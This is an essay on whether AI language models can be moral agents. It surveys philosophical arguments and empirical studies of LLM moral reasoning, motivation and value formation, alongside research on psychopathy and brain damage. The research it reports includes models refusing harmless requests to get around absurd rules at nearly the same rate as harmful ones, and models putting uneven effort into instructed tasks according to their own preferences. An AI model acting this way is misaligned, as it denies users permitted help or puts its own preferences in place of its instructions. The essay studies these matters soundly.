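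- **Moral norms vary between cultures and domains.** No clever question gets around this, and Haas and colleagues think it may take a global initiative to develop tests for particular cultures.

Oh and Demberg (2025) found in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* that relabelling the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" was enough to change models' moral judgments. Swapping details in and out is the same kind of check as moving the woman's operation or changing her surname, so it tests responsiveness to reasons fairly directly. May said in April 2026 that he didn't think current AI systems had moral competence, though future ones might.

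Lu (2026), in *Meta-ethics and AI*, holds that current language models don't reason morally at all, because they produce moral judgments by predicting the next token and can't work out for themselves which principles to follow. Requiring moral agents to work out their own principles seems too strict, since nurses are moral agents and few of them have done so. Like Keshet's argument about sampling, the point about tokens doesn't establish which considerations determine the answer, and we need experiments to find that out.

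### What the tests have found

Most experiments so far have been poor tests of whether language models can identify what matters morally in a situation. *Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, 2026) surveys 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that evaluate the moral competence of language models. Almost all of them use scenarios that already single out what matters morally. For example, "A nurse promised to ring a patient before her operation and forgot" leaves a model little to identify. A working agent would have to find the promise among a day's call logs, rotas and messages, but the survey found only one paper that gave models a raw stream of information. All but one of the papers had models give verdicts, but only 48% had them give justifications, and 33% tested in some way whether models pick out what is morally relevant. Three papers (4%) tested whether models can tell when they need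 more information before judging.

Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, tried to fill some of these gaps. They divided moral competence into five tasks: identifying the morally relevant features of a case, weighing them, saying what reasons they provide, combining the reasons into a judgment, and spotting what further information would help. In their first experiment, six models and a group of lay people did all five tasks for 12 scenarios from published research, and 590 other people compared the answers in pairs. For the second, Kilov and colleagues wrote 12 new scenarios that buried the relevant features among irrelevant details and avoided morally loaded language. They added answers from professional philosophers and recruited 586 new judges.

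The table shows how often judges would prefer each model's answer to a lay person's on the first task, which was to identify morally relevant features. The percentages are converted from the log-odds in the paper.

| Model | Published scenarios | New scenarios |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 58% | No clear difference |
| o1 | 56% | No clear difference |
| DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 47% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53% | 41% |
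| Llama 3.3 | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | No clear difference | 45% |

When the scenarios no longer identified the relevant features, no model was better than lay people at noticing them, and three were worse. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash were also worse at weighing the features. The models still did about as well as lay people at giving reasons and reaching conclusions. The philosophers did no better than lay people on any task, which may mean that philosophical training doesn't help much or that lay judges don't reward what philosophers are good at.

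It isn't clear why the models did worse. The new scenarios were noisier but also less familiar, and the models may have seen the published ones in training. A new group of lay people answered the new scenarios, and that group may have been better. The researchers also chose the best human answer to each scenario but took each model's first answer, so they compared the models with good human answers rather than typical ones. Even then, the differences were modest, and the weakest model would still win about two comparisons in five.

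Those models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones seem much harder to distract. In *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (July 2026), Kilov, Yanik Guyot and colleagues tested eight models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models listed the morally relevant features of 1,000 scenarios, with and without distractions. The distractions were irrelevant details, an unrelated earlier chat, or a short emotional story of the kind that *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) had introduced. The researchers compared the lists using software that scores how similar two texts are in meaning, up to a maximum of 1. On average, each model's lists for the same scenario with and without distractions scored between 0.80 and 0.86, compared with 0.57 to 0.69 for lists about unrelated scenarios. The distractions often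 changed how many features a model listed, but the content stayed much the same.

This is good evidence that irrelevant noise no longer disrupts leading models, but weaker evidence that they notice the right things. The paper includes no new comparison with humans. It warns that a model could look perfectly stable by giving the same vague list every time, although the lower scores for unrelated scenarios suggest that these models weren't doing that. I worry more about what the models leave out.

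A model's lists could still score above 0.9 if it first listed six considerations about the missed call, then under noise repeated five of them exactly but left out the promise.

Scores on whole pieces of moral reasoning have also risen, partly because researchers have changed how they measure it. *MoReBench* (Chiu et al., 2026) scored models' reasoning about dilemmas against criteria that philosophers had written for each one. The best models scored around 60% to 70%, according to Lazar's *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, but nobody knows what a philosopher would have scored. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) therefore had models write criteria too, so that models and philosophers could be compared on the same task. In results from June 2026, the models' criteria covered 83% to 89% of the considerations in the philosophers' criteria and contained at least 2.26 times as many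 distinct considerations overall. A longer list isn't necessarily better, because moral judgment includes knowing which considerations to leave out.

Lazar, who worked on several of these studies, thinks that leading models are probably better at moral reasoning than the median human. But he distinguishes recognising and understanding reasons from being disposed to act on them, and the evidence about that disposition is more mixed. In *Blind Refusal* (2026), he and two colleagues tested how models respond to requests for help getting around unjust or absurd rules, where helping would harm nobody, and to requests that a model ought to refuse. OpenAI's GPT models refused both at nearly the same high rate, while Grok agreed to help with many of both. Claude and Gemini distinguished better between the two kinds of request.

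Lazar attributes these failures to training, not a lack of ability. Even so, a model that refuses whether or not a rule has a point isn't responding to the reasons for following it. The hospital's agent would have the same flaw if it let the woman go into surgery without her results because managers had banned outgoing calls during a phone fault and forgotten to lift the ban.

Another test that Lazar describes in the same 2026 essay checks whether a consideration counts for more as it gets stronger. Researchers wrote seven versions of each of 100 statements, ordered from the weakest reason for choosing an option to the strongest, and had models choose between each version and various alternatives. A coherent model should choose the stronger versions more often. The best models scored between 70% and 80% for coherence, against 10% for a base model, which has had no training beyond text prediction.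 Even with the best models, there were still many cases in which a stronger reason made a model less likely to choose an option.

### Does judgment need rules?

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015) argue in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons* that machines can't replicate moral judgment, even in principle. They were writing about autonomous weapons, but their argument applies to any machine. They claim that morality isn't codifiable, meaning that no set of rules gives the right answer in every case, so a moral agent also needs judgment. They also claim that a machine can only follow the rules that someone programs into it.

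The claim about morality is plausible. "Call patients when you have promised to" is a good rule, but the nurse should break it if another patient's heart stops, and perhaps if the laboratory has just found a mistake in the results. But if the woman has to decide within the hour whether to have surgery, the nurse should probably call anyway and tell her about the mistake. The list of exceptions has no obvious end.

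The claim about machines applies better to the temp's manual than to systems that learn. Lu contrasts two game-playing programs. Deep Blue, which beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, relied on brute-force search and human-designed rules for evaluating positions. AlphaGo learned to play Go, first with guidance from human games, and its successors learned by playing against themselves. The Go programs found strategies that professional players later studied and adopted. Nobody had to write down what makes a good move, just as developers don't have to list every circumstance in which a promise lapses before a language model can discuss one sensibly.

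Purves and colleagues could reply that a learning system still follows rules, because arithmetic turns its input into output. But those aren't moral rules, and the fact that nobody can list every exception to a promise doesn't show that no computation could recognise the exceptions. This second claim is much stronger, and it would also rule out the nurse's judgment if her brain's workings are computable. Semler similarly argues that uncodifiability is a problem with one way of programming machines. Lazar even treats it as a reason to want machines with moral judgment, because AI agents will face far more situations than any list of rules could cover.

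The argument does raise a problem for training and testing these systems. If nobody can write down all the right answers, developers have to rely on examples and people's approval, and a model may learn something that matches good judgment only in the cases they tried. Testers face the same difficulty, since three-quarters of the papers in Snoswell and colleagues' survey compared models' verdicts with reference answers, even though reasonable people often disagree about the right answer. We can't fully check a nurse's judgment either, but we have much more experience of how human judgment goes wrong.

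## Must a moral agent care about doing right, and must its motives be its own?

The nurse could judge every case correctly and still not ring anyone. She might know that the woman is waiting, see why it matters and explain it perfectly to a trainee, then go home because the woman's worry means nothing to her. More understanding wouldn't help, because she lacks the motivation to act on what she knows.

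### Judging rightly without caring

An "amoralist" is someone who makes sincere moral judgements but is completely unmoved by them. Philosophers disagree about whether such a person is possible. Motivational internalists think that anyone who sincerely judges that she ought to do something must have some motivation to do it, even if laziness or fear outweighs it. Motivational externalists think that judgement and motivation usually go together only because most people happen to care about morality.

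"Internalism" here is a claim about how an agent's moral judgments are connected to its motivation, not the view that moral agency depends on internal conditions. An externalist about motivation can still believe that caring about doing right is an internal condition of moral agency.

Internalists point out that we doubt people's sincerity when their moral talk never affects them. If the nurse says that she ought to keep her promises but never feels any pull to keep one, she may not mean it. R. M. Hare suggested that such people use moral words in inverted commas, to report what others call wrong. Externalists can reply that an amoralist might judge hard cases that nobody has discussed better than her colleagues do, in which case she can't just be repeating their opinions.

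Michael Smith has a better argument for internalism. When a good person changes her mind about what is right, her motivation reliably changes too. Smith thinks externalists can explain this only by giving her a general desire to do whatever is right. He objects that this misdescribes good people, because a good nurse cares about her patient and not about rightness as such. But the nurse could surely care about both, with the general desire mattering most when she is unsure what to do. Many internalists limit their claim to people who are thinking rationally, because severe depression seems able to take away someone's motivation without changing her moral judgements.

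On either view in this dispute, a language model's good answers to moral questions don't show that it cares about doing right. If strict internalists are correct, a model that gives excellent verdicts but isn't disposed to act on any of them isn't really making moral judgements. If externalists are correct, the model might understand morality completely and still have no moral motives.

Neither view implies that a moral agent must *actually* care. If caring were a condition of moral agency, the nurse could escape blame by being callous enough, when her callousness is exactly what people would blame her for. It is more plausible that a moral agent must be able to care. A callous adult typically has this ability and a newborn doesn't. (Psychopaths are a harder case, which depends partly on the role of emotion.)

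### Good will and moral worth

Strawson thought that when we resent or thank people, we are responding to the good will, ill will or indifference that their actions show, which philosophers call "quality of will". Nomy Arpaly uses this idea to explain moral worth, which is how much praise or blame someone deserves for an action. Nailer's *Moral Agency* (2022) builds on Arpaly's account to develop a theory of who counts as a moral agent.

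According to Arpaly, someone deserves praise for a right action if her reason for doing it is the reason it is right. A person who gives to charity only for the tax deduction does the right thing but deserves no praise. Nor does someone who gives because he sincerely believes that minimising his tax bill is a moral duty, since he does good only by accident. Similarly, the nurse deserves no praise if she rings the woman only because managers audit the calls.

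People can deserve blame for ill will or for insufficient good will. A husband shows ill will if he upsets his wife because he enjoys seeing her upset, and insufficient good will if he does so because he never thinks about her feelings. A nurse who forgets to call usually shows insufficient good will too. We can blame someone for insufficient good will only if they are capable of good will, since otherwise we would have to blame newborns too.

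Arpaly's best-known example is Huckleberry Finn, who helps Jim escape from slavery while believing that this is stealing and therefore wrong. He helps because he has come to see Jim as a person, though he hasn't consciously realised this. Huck is the reverse of the amoralist, because he makes the wrong judgement but cares about the right thing. If he deserves praise, as seems plausible, a moral agent can act well without thinking its action is right.

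Unlike Wolf, Nailer blames JoJo, the dictator's son who can't see that torture is wrong, because JoJo acts from ill will. On Nailer's view, being unable to know better excuses only people whose fault is too little good will. Nailer uses "blame" to mean only the judgement that someone is morally bad, and leaves open whether anyone may resent or punish JoJo.

### Desires about other people's minds

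Nailer argues that an agent can act from good or ill will only if it can have desires about other people's mental states. Nailer imagines a thermostat that keeps an egg in an incubator at the right temperature for hatching. It has something like a belief (its reading) and something like a desire (its setting). Even if we attach its sensor to the chick inside, so that it tracks another creature's condition directly, it doesn't seem to be a moral agent. A father who checks his feverish daughter's temperature wants it to fall, but ultimately because he cares how she feels, whereas the thermostat can't represent how anyone feels.

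Nailer says something similar about autonomy and fairness. A doctor who asks for consent out of respect wants the patient to think about the treatment, whereas a doctor who only wants to keep his licence doesn't mind whether she does. Nobody objects that some people own more atoms than others, because nobody cares about atoms as such. So to want a fair distribution of something, an agent must represent it as something people care about.

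Here is how the four promisers do on Nailer's proposal.

- **The nurse** passes easily. She can want the woman to know her results and to stop worrying.
- **The three-year-old** probably passes too. Nailer tentatively dates this ability to about 18 months, and calls it "basic" moral agency. "Flexible" moral agency, which involves justifying and improving one's conduct in the light of moral reasons, comes no earlier than about three and a half. So the boy can do wrong by teasing his sister because he wants her to cry. But his missed call shows no ill will, and he may not yet be able to want a stranger to *know* something.
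- **The hospital company** is outside Nailer's account, which covers only individuals. If we extend it to groups, a policy that patients must have time to think about their results has the right content. But Arpaly requires people to want the right things for their own sake. If the hospital would drop the policy as soon as regulators stopped checking, what it wanted was to keep its licence.
- **The language-model agent** might have the goal that the woman knows her results, or only the goal that her record says "patient informed". To find out which, we could give it a chance to achieve one without the other. Suppose its call goes to voicemail and the software marks the task complete. If the agent keeps trying to reach her, it has a better claim to want her to know. If it stops, it looks more like the thermostat.

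Nailer thinks this ability is both necessary and sufficient for basic moral agency. But a program could do nothing except play poker, betting so as to make its opponents believe it has a strong hand. Its goal would be about other people's mental states, yet it wouldn't seem to be a moral agent. Unlike a human player, it couldn't also want its opponents not to suffer. The proposal works better if it requires the ability to have desires about people's welfare, autonomy or fair treatment in particular.

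The claim that the ability is necessary is more secure, though some environmentalists would reject it. Someone might want to save an ancient forest for its own sake, without thinking of any creature that lives there or visits it. Nailer would presumably treat this like a hobby farmer's concern for his crops, which Nailer doesn't consider a moral concern.

### Does a trained model want anything?

Whether the language-model agent can want the woman to know her results depends on what a desire is. Semler quotes a popular account from Philip Pettit that defines a desire by its function, as a state that works with beliefs to produce action, whatever it feels like, if it feels like anything. A rival account says that wanting something involves enjoying it or looking forward to it. Semler objects that if satisfying a desire causes pleasure, the desire and the pleasure must be different things. We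 also often want things, such as a marker to write on a whiteboard, without any particular feeling. Semler thinks an agent without consciousness could want others to be well off, and might even have more desires for others than for itself, because it would feel no benefit from getting what it wanted.

Even on this account, a desire is more than a habit. Psychologists who study animal learning tell the two apart by making a reward less attractive. For example, they train rats to press a lever for food, then make the food cause illness. A rat that was pressing to get the food will stop, while one acting from habit will keep pressing. We can run a similar check on the hospital's agent. If the surgeon has already given the woman her results in person, an agent that wanted her to know them no longer has that reason to ring.

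Hakli and Mäkelä (2016), in *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility*, look for a robot's motives in its reward function, the formula that scores its behaviour in reinforcement learning. They argue that without an objective like this, a robot wouldn't do anything, including learn. This fits a robot that keeps learning from rewards while it works, but it fits a typical language model less well. Developers use rewards to adjust the model's weights during training, and the finished model then answers the hospital's phones without receiving any. It has tendencies that the rewards strengthened. If adults praise a girl for sharing, she may come to want praise, or she may come to want her friends to be happy. We can't tell which from the praise alone, so we have to look at what she does when nobody is watching.

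### What models say they value and what they do

Several studies from 2026 compare the values that models state with the values their behaviour suggests. In *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) gave ten leading models and 55 people a standard questionnaire about ten basic values, such as benevolence and security. They then asked both groups to choose what to do in scenarios drawn from a set of 3,000, which were based on requests for advice on Reddit. The correlation between stated values and choices was only 0.3 for the models and 0.4 for the people, where 1 would be a perfect match. If we concluded from this weak match that models have no real values, we would have to conclude almost the same about people.

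Reasoning before answering doesn't necessarily make a language model's advice match the values it states. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models: When Reasoning Fails to Align Values and Actions* (2026) compared the values models said they would encourage when advising someone with the advice they gave, both immediately and after four steps of written reasoning.

Choosing an answer or writing advice is very different from acting. *Agent-ValueBench* (2026) tested 14 models in more than 60,000 runs on tasks they had to carry out as agents. For four of the models, it presented the same items both as multiple-choice questions and as tasks, and it argues that an agent's values can differ meaningfully from those of the underlying model. If so, the hospital may learn little from a questionnaire about how its agent will treat patients.

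*Value Leakage* (2026) comes closest to measuring motivation, because it looks at effort. The researchers told models to send money to various recipients using a tool that always returned an error, and counted how many times each model tried. They also asked the models to rate, from 0 to 100, how much they liked the idea of a donation to each recipient, and averaged 50 answers. All the models tried more times for some recipients than for others, and they tended to try more for those they rated higher.

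| Model | Correlation between stated liking and effort | Share of the variation in effort that liking accounts for |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.62 | 38% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.50 | 25% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.42 | 18% |

Gemini was notably more persistent overall than the other models. Some models also persisted more when they had chosen the recipient themselves, and which recipient they chose didn't fully explain the difference.

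On a functional account of desire, this is fairly good evidence that the models have preferences, since the same attitude seems to affect both what they say and how hard they work. It is weaker evidence of good will. The models were told to send the money whoever the recipient was, so trying harder for favourites is a bit like a nurse redialling three times for patients she likes and once for the rest. She has motives, but not the ones we would want her to have. The experiment also doesn't show why a model likes a recipient. It might be responding to the good a charity does, or to how warmly people write about it.

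Huang and colleagues also found that the ten models, from five American and five Chinese companies, made almost identical choices in the scenarios. Correlations between the models were close to 1, while those between people ranged from -0.79 to 0.98. This similarity raises the question of whether the models' values are their own.

### Can a designed agent be the source of its actions?

Johnson argues that computers "will be the products (direct or indirect) of human behavior", however independently they come to behave. Others, including the philosopher Thomas Powers in 2006, have described machines as advanced tools that people make for a purpose. *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents*, by Grodzinsky and colleagues, adds that even when a program has changed so much that its designer no longer recognizes it, the designer's constraints helped set the direction of that change.

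Grodzinsky and colleagues use this to argue that designers remain responsible for what their programs do, which is reasonable. But it doesn't follow that the program isn't responsible. A gang leader who trains a teenager to steal is responsible for the thefts, and the teenager may be responsible too. (How much blame an AI system's makers should bear is a separate matter.)

Behdadi and Munthe describe the usual reply, that people are programmed too. Powers (2013) compares the DNA a child inherits to hardware and software, and its upbringing to instructions from outside. Floridi and Sanders likewise point to genes and education. If having outside causes stops something from being the source of its actions, then people are not the source of theirs either. Floridi and Sanders add that software often has no single designer with a clear intention, because large teams build it from ready-made parts,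 other programs may write some of it, and it may later change itself.

This is a good reply to the simple version of the argument, but it treats all outside causes alike, which we don't normally do. Persuading someone to change her mind and hypnotising her are both outside causes, yet most people think only hypnosis makes the result less her own.

### A change of values overnight

Mele's case of Ann and Beth, two philosophers with identical values, relies on this difference between causes. In *Moral Responsibility: Agents' Histories and Little Agents* (2025), Mele says the most powerful cases are those where someone has worked on her character for years and manipulators reverse it overnight. Here is a version with two nurses.

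Grace has grown callous over twenty years. She noticed each time she left a patient waiting, found an excuse, and eventually stopped looking for excuses. Helen spent the same twenty years learning to be attentive, and she succeeded. On Monday night, without her knowledge, manipulators erase Helen's values and give her an exact copy of Grace's. On Tuesday, each of them promises a patient a call and doesn't make it. The argument then goes as follows:

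1. On Tuesday, Grace and Helen have the same values. They reason in the same way, and each approves of her values when she reflects on them.
2. They do the same thing for the same reasons.
3. Grace is responsible for the missed call, but Helen isn't.
4. The difference can't come from anything in their present states, so it must come from their pasts.

Mele doesn't conclude that a responsible agent must have the right kind of past. His condition is that she mustn't have a particular kind of bad one. She isn't responsible for an action if all of the following are true:

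- For years, her values ruled out even wanting to do such a thing.
- She was responsible for having those values.
- Someone has recently and radically changed them, without her consent and through no fault of hers.
- The new values make the action attractive. She either can't bring herself to do otherwise, or could do so only because of other values that the manipulators gave her.

The condition is negative because Mele doesn't want to rule out "instant agents", who come into existence as fully formed adults. One of his examples, Athena, appears by magic with a full set of beliefs and values and the ability to give up any of them. Mele isn't sure she is possible, but if she is, he thinks she might be responsible for the first thing she does.

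Some philosophers reject the third step and hold Helen responsible. Nailer agrees with Arpaly about Patty Hearst, whose kidnappers brainwashed her into joining their terrorist group in the 1970s. Arpaly says that Hearst seemed to be a wholehearted terrorist by the time of her trial, and that it matters little how she became one.

Nailer also uses four cases from Derk Pereboom, in each of which a man called Plum kills a man called White for selfish reasons. In the first, neuroscientists control Plum's desires from moment to moment by pressing buttons. In the second, they programmed him at birth. In the third, his upbringing made him selfish. In the fourth, he is an ordinary man in a world where earlier causes determine everything. Pereboom thinks Plum is clearly blameless in the first case and that no difference between neighbouring cases matters, and he concludes that Plum is blameless in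 the fourth too. Nailer reverses the argument. If an ordinary murderer is blameworthy, and no difference between the cases matters, then Plum is also blameworthy when the neuroscientists are pressing the buttons.

Nailer prefers to start from the ordinary murderer because we have plenty of experience blaming ordinary wrongdoers and none blaming people under remote control. But nearly everyone we have experience blaming has an ordinary past, so we can't use that experience to judge whether an ordinary past matters.

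The two sides may also disagree less than it appears. Nailer's kind of blame is only a judgement about what someone is like, and Helen is callous on Tuesday. We can accept that and still think it would be unfair to punish or even resent her. Mele's condition also covers particular actions, so it gives Helen something more like an excuse than an exemption. She can still understand what she did, and if she keeps neglecting patients for the next ten years, most people will eventually blame her.

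### Is training more like upbringing or rewiring?

Hakli and Mäkelä use Mele's ideas to argue that robots can't be moral agents, even if engineers give them consciousness, emotions and the ability to reflect on their values. They repeat the argument in *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents* (2019). They accept that outside causes shape people too, but say that the kind of cause matters, and that engineering is closer to brainwashing than to growing up.

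Mele's negative condition doesn't support this. It applies to people like Helen, who had values of their own until someone erased them, and a newly built robot had none to erase. Hakli and Mäkelä rely instead on an older idea of Mele's. He imagines a devil who creates an agent with certain values and no ability to give them up. Mele calls such values "compelled" and says the agent doesn't authentically possess them. Hakli and Mäkelä say the same about a robot's basic objectives. They contrast the robot with a mercenary who adopted his father's violent values, came to doubt them and became a peace activist.

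But people also have values they can't give up. Most parents couldn't stop caring about their children if they tried, and they didn't make themselves that way. Hakli and Mäkelä can't reply that evolution isn't an agent, because they say compulsion doesn't have to come from an agent. So either parental love isn't authentic, or an unchosen value can be a person's own even if they can't give it up. The second seems much more plausible.

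Training a language model also differs from installing a fixed objective. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes what it calls a constitution, a document that describes the character and values it wants Claude to have and gives reasons for them. The document plays a part in Claude's training. Good parents explain their reasons too, which manipulators don't usually do. But training adjusts the model's weights until it behaves as the document describes, whether or not the reasons are any good. A model trained this way would probably endorse its values if asked, but Helen would endorse hers too.

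The comparison also depends on whether developers are training a new model or changing one that is already at work.

| | Grace | Helen | New model | Model that developers retrain after a year of use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Did it have settled values before? | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, or something like them |
| Did someone else choose the new values? | No | Yes | Largely | Largely |
| Could it question them as they formed? | Yes | No | Hardly | Perhaps, if developers asked it |
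| Can it give them up later? | Yes, with effort | Perhaps | Not lastingly, unless it has a memory or more training | Same as a new model |

A new model is more like a small child than like Helen. In *On Manipulated Agents and History-Sensitive Compatibilism* (2021), McKenna suggests that Mele's requirement should apply only to developed agents, because a toddler's starting values are a matter of luck. Mele isn't convinced. He imagines manipulators giving a nice little boy called Mickey a nasty boy's values overnight, just before the first action for which he might be responsible. It seems unfair to blame Mickey for being unkind the next morning, and Mele thinks this is partly because Mickey had already shaped his own character a little.

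The retrained model is more like Mickey or Helen. Suppose the hospital's agent has rung patients reliably for a year, and then an update makes it care more about saving money on calls. If it was a moral agent before the update, it now has a claim to an excuse that a model that had those values from the start wouldn't have.

Gudmunsen proposes a more precise test. An agent isn't autonomous in doing something if the "causal source" of its action is something another agent did. The causal source is the earlier factor that would still cause the action across the widest range of changes in circumstances. The manipulators are the causal source of Helen's missed call if they would have made her callous whatever she had been like before. Parents rarely have that much control. Gudmunsen concludes that design usually undermines autonomy but doesn't have to, since designers could leave an agent's values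 to something like an evolutionary process. In *Designing responsible agents* (2025), he argues that designed agents can be responsible on every mainstream theory of responsibility, though agents that meet the conditions of some theories would be much harder to build.

On this test, a model's honesty may not be its own if its developers would have kept training it until it was honest. But suppose the model also tries harder for certain charities, and this preference came from many causes, with no decision by the developers standing out among them. That preference could pass the test. The model would then be more autonomous in its accidental biases than in the honesty its developers deliberately taught it. This seems backwards, since we don't think a woman's kindness is any less her own because her parents were determined to raise a kind daughter.

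Gudmunsen also suggests that a system that learns from human feedback is deferring to its supervisors, because it accepts their word about what is right. Children also start out this way. But a three-year-old will eventually be able to tell his mother she is wrong and give a reason she hadn't thought of. I suspect this ability matters more than where his values came from.

It is hard to test whether a language model can think critically about its own moral commitments. If someone argues cleverly that promises to patients don't matter, a model that agrees may only be gullible, while one that disagrees may have thought the matter through or may be unable to think about it at all. A better test would give the model good and bad arguments for changing its mind, equally well written and insistent, and check whether only the good ones affect its next relevant decision.

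## Must a moral agent have emotions, or feel anything at all?

Suppose the hospital's agent passed a test like that. It changes its mind about promises only when someone gives it a good reason, and it keeps ringing until the woman has her results. If she went into surgery without them, the nurse would probably feel terrible, while the agent might feel nothing. Many people would say that this is why only the nurse can do wrong. They might have any of three claims in mind:

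- **The guidance claim:** emotions guide moral judgement in humans.
- **The role claim:** moral judgement is impossible without something that does the job emotions do in humans, whether or not anyone feels it.
- **The feeling claim:** moral judgement is impossible without felt emotion.

On her way to the car park, the nurse feels a pang of guilt. It reminds her of the promise, makes the call seem more urgent than getting home, and hurts a little. An AI agent might have an internal state that reminded it of a promise and made the call seem urgent but didn't hurt. Such a state could satisfy the role claim but not the feeling claim. The guidance claim is only about human psychology, so it doesn't exclude any other kind of agent.

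Philosophers call felt experience phenomenal consciousness, meaning that there is something it is like to be in pain or to feel guilty. Semler contrasts it with access consciousness, which means only that information is available to other mental systems, such as memory and reasoning. She accepts that a moral agent needs this second kind. A "philosophical zombie" is an imaginary being that has access consciousness but no experience. It works exactly as a human does, so it screams and pulls its hand off a hot stove, but it feels no pain. A zombie nurse would meet the requirement in the role claim, because something in her would do everything that guilt does in us, but she would not meet the requirement in the feeling claim, because she would feel no guilt.

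### Psychopaths and classroom rules

Much of the human evidence comes from studies of psychopaths, because researchers have long described them as intelligent people without guilt or empathy. The psychiatrist Hervey Cleckley, whose 1941 book shaped the modern diagnosis, compared the condition to colour-blindness. If he was right, psychopaths show what happens to moral judgement in intelligent people who lack emotion.

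The most influential test is a 1995 study by the psychologist R. J. R. Blair. *Psychopaths and blame* (2013) explains the task he used, which researchers had designed for children. Children as young as three say that talking in class is fine if the teacher allows it, but that hitting is wrong even with the teacher's permission. They treat the rule against talking as conventional and the rule against hitting as moral. Blair expected psychopaths to treat moral rules as conventional, but they tended to say that breaking any rule was wrong, even with permission.

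Blair's explanation was that psychopaths don't empathise with victims, and so don't see suffering as a reason not to hurt people whatever the authorities say. That would explain the mistake he predicted much better than the one he found, because someone who saw nothing wrong with hurting people apart from the rule against it should have said that hitting was fine with permission. Sackris, in *The Disunity of Moral Judgment*, suggests that the men wanted to seem especially moral because they were locked up in a treatment facility. The study also included only ten psychopaths, and only six of them failed to draw the distinction as the comparison group did.

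Aharoni and colleagues (2012), in *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?*, gave a version of the task to 109 prisoners with varying degrees of psychopathy. They used a forced choice between moral and conventional wrongs, to make it harder to look good by calling everything immoral. A prisoner's total psychopathy score didn't predict his performance, but some individual components of psychopathy did, as did IQ. Sackris says that every attempt to replicate Blair's result has failed. This leaves very little support for moral colour-blindness, though psychopathic traits may still make some difference to the task.

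Other tests give similar results. *Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass?* (Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld, 2016) combined 23 studies with a total of 4,376 participants. Psychopathy had a correlation of 0.16 with choices in dilemmas about harming one person to save several, and 0.10 with scores on tests of moral reasoning. It therefore accounts for less than 3% of the variation in the choices and about 1% of the variation in the scores. Even the larger correlation may not show a defect, because the "atypical" choice was to sacrifice one person to save several, which many moral philosophers think is right.

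Psychopathic traits may have more to do with what people would do than with what they think is right. For each moral dilemma in *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment* (2013), 102 students said whether an act was acceptable and whether they would do it. Students with more psychopathic traits were more willing to sacrifice someone, but no more likely to call it acceptable. This fits the popular idea that psychopaths know right from wrong and don't care, but the support is modest because the traits were measured by questionnaire in students, not diagnosed. But a study of American online workers in *Beyond Trolleyology* (2024) suggests that psychopathic traits are associated with differences both in people's own standards and in their grasp of what society accepts.

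### Do psychopaths lack empathy?

People with psychopathy apparently make nearly normal moral judgements, which seems to count against the role claim if they lack moral emotions, but their emotions may be nearly normal too. Palo Alto University's *When Does a Man Become a Monster?* summarises a 2025 review in which Rasmus Rosenberg Larsen and three colleagues examined 66 studies that measured empathy, or the ability to recognise emotions, in 5,711 people. All the studies used the standard psychopathy checklist, which has 20 items worth up to two points each and a usual threshold of 25 or 30.

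The studies reported 1,672 results, of which only 182 (11%) were statistically significant. Chance alone would make about 5% significant at the usual threshold, so there may be a small difference, although selective reporting could also explain the excess. Larsen and colleagues couldn't estimate the size of any difference because too many studies left out the necessary figures. They also warn that some of the empathy tests may not be valid.

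If psychopaths have roughly normal empathy, their roughly normal moral judgements are not evidence about moral judgement without empathy. Philosophers on both sides have used psychopaths as a natural experiment in removing moral emotion, but it isn't clear that psychopaths are missing a moral emotion. They may lack guilt even if they have empathy, since the checklist used to diagnose psychopathy includes a lack of remorse, and someone could share a victim's distress without blaming himself for it. But clinicians find remorse hard to score reliably, so the diagnosis is weak evidence about guilt as well.

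### Brain damage and moral dilemmas

People with brain damage offer a clearer test, because their emotional changes have a known cause. In 2007 Michael Koenigs and colleagues studied six people with damage to both sides of the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region above the eyes that is important for social emotions. The six had normal intelligence and could still state social and moral rules, but showed much less empathy, guilt and embarrassment than other people. The researchers compared their answers to 50 scenarios with those of 12 healthy people and 12 people with damage elsewhere in the brain.

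The three groups gave similar answers when there was no moral issue, when the harm was indirect, and when the harm was direct but obviously unjustified. But the six patients said yes much more often than the others when someone had to do something horrible at close quarters to save more people, such as smothering a crying baby so that soldiers wouldn't find and kill everyone in hiding.

This is good evidence for the guidance claim, since emotion seems to be part of why most of us refuse to smother the baby. It counts somewhat against the role claim, because most of the patients' moral judgement survived. But they still had some emotion, and the damage happened in adulthood, after they had learned right from wrong with their emotions intact. Emotion might be a developmental condition, essential for acquiring moral judgement but much less important for keeping it.

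We can't assume that psychopaths have the same problem as these patients. *Psychopathy and medial frontal cortex* (Deming, Griffiths and colleagues, 2024), a review that Koenigs co-wrote, mostly found no relationship between psychopathy and the part of the brain that includes this region. Sackris also mentions a person whose conception of morality was unaffected by the loss of the whole limbic system, a set of structures that researchers closely associate with emotion.

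Sackris points out that, on some psychological theories, we make everyday decisions partly by asking how we feel about the options. If psychopaths had generally dampened emotions, they should therefore also have trouble choosing clothes or food. This suggests a weak version of the role claim, which is probably true, that any agent needs something that makes it favour some options over others, but even a chess program meets that condition. The role claim rules out interesting candidates for moral agency only if it specifies which functions of emotion are essential to *moral* judgement, such as making other people's suffering count.

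### Empathy and autism

If moral agency requires any feeling, empathy is the obvious candidate. Jeanette Kennett and Elisa Aaltola disagree about whether it is necessary, and both rely on a comparison between psychopaths and autistic people. According to Semler, Kennett argued in 2002 that empathy can't be necessary, because autistic people lack it but still deliberate and make moral judgements.

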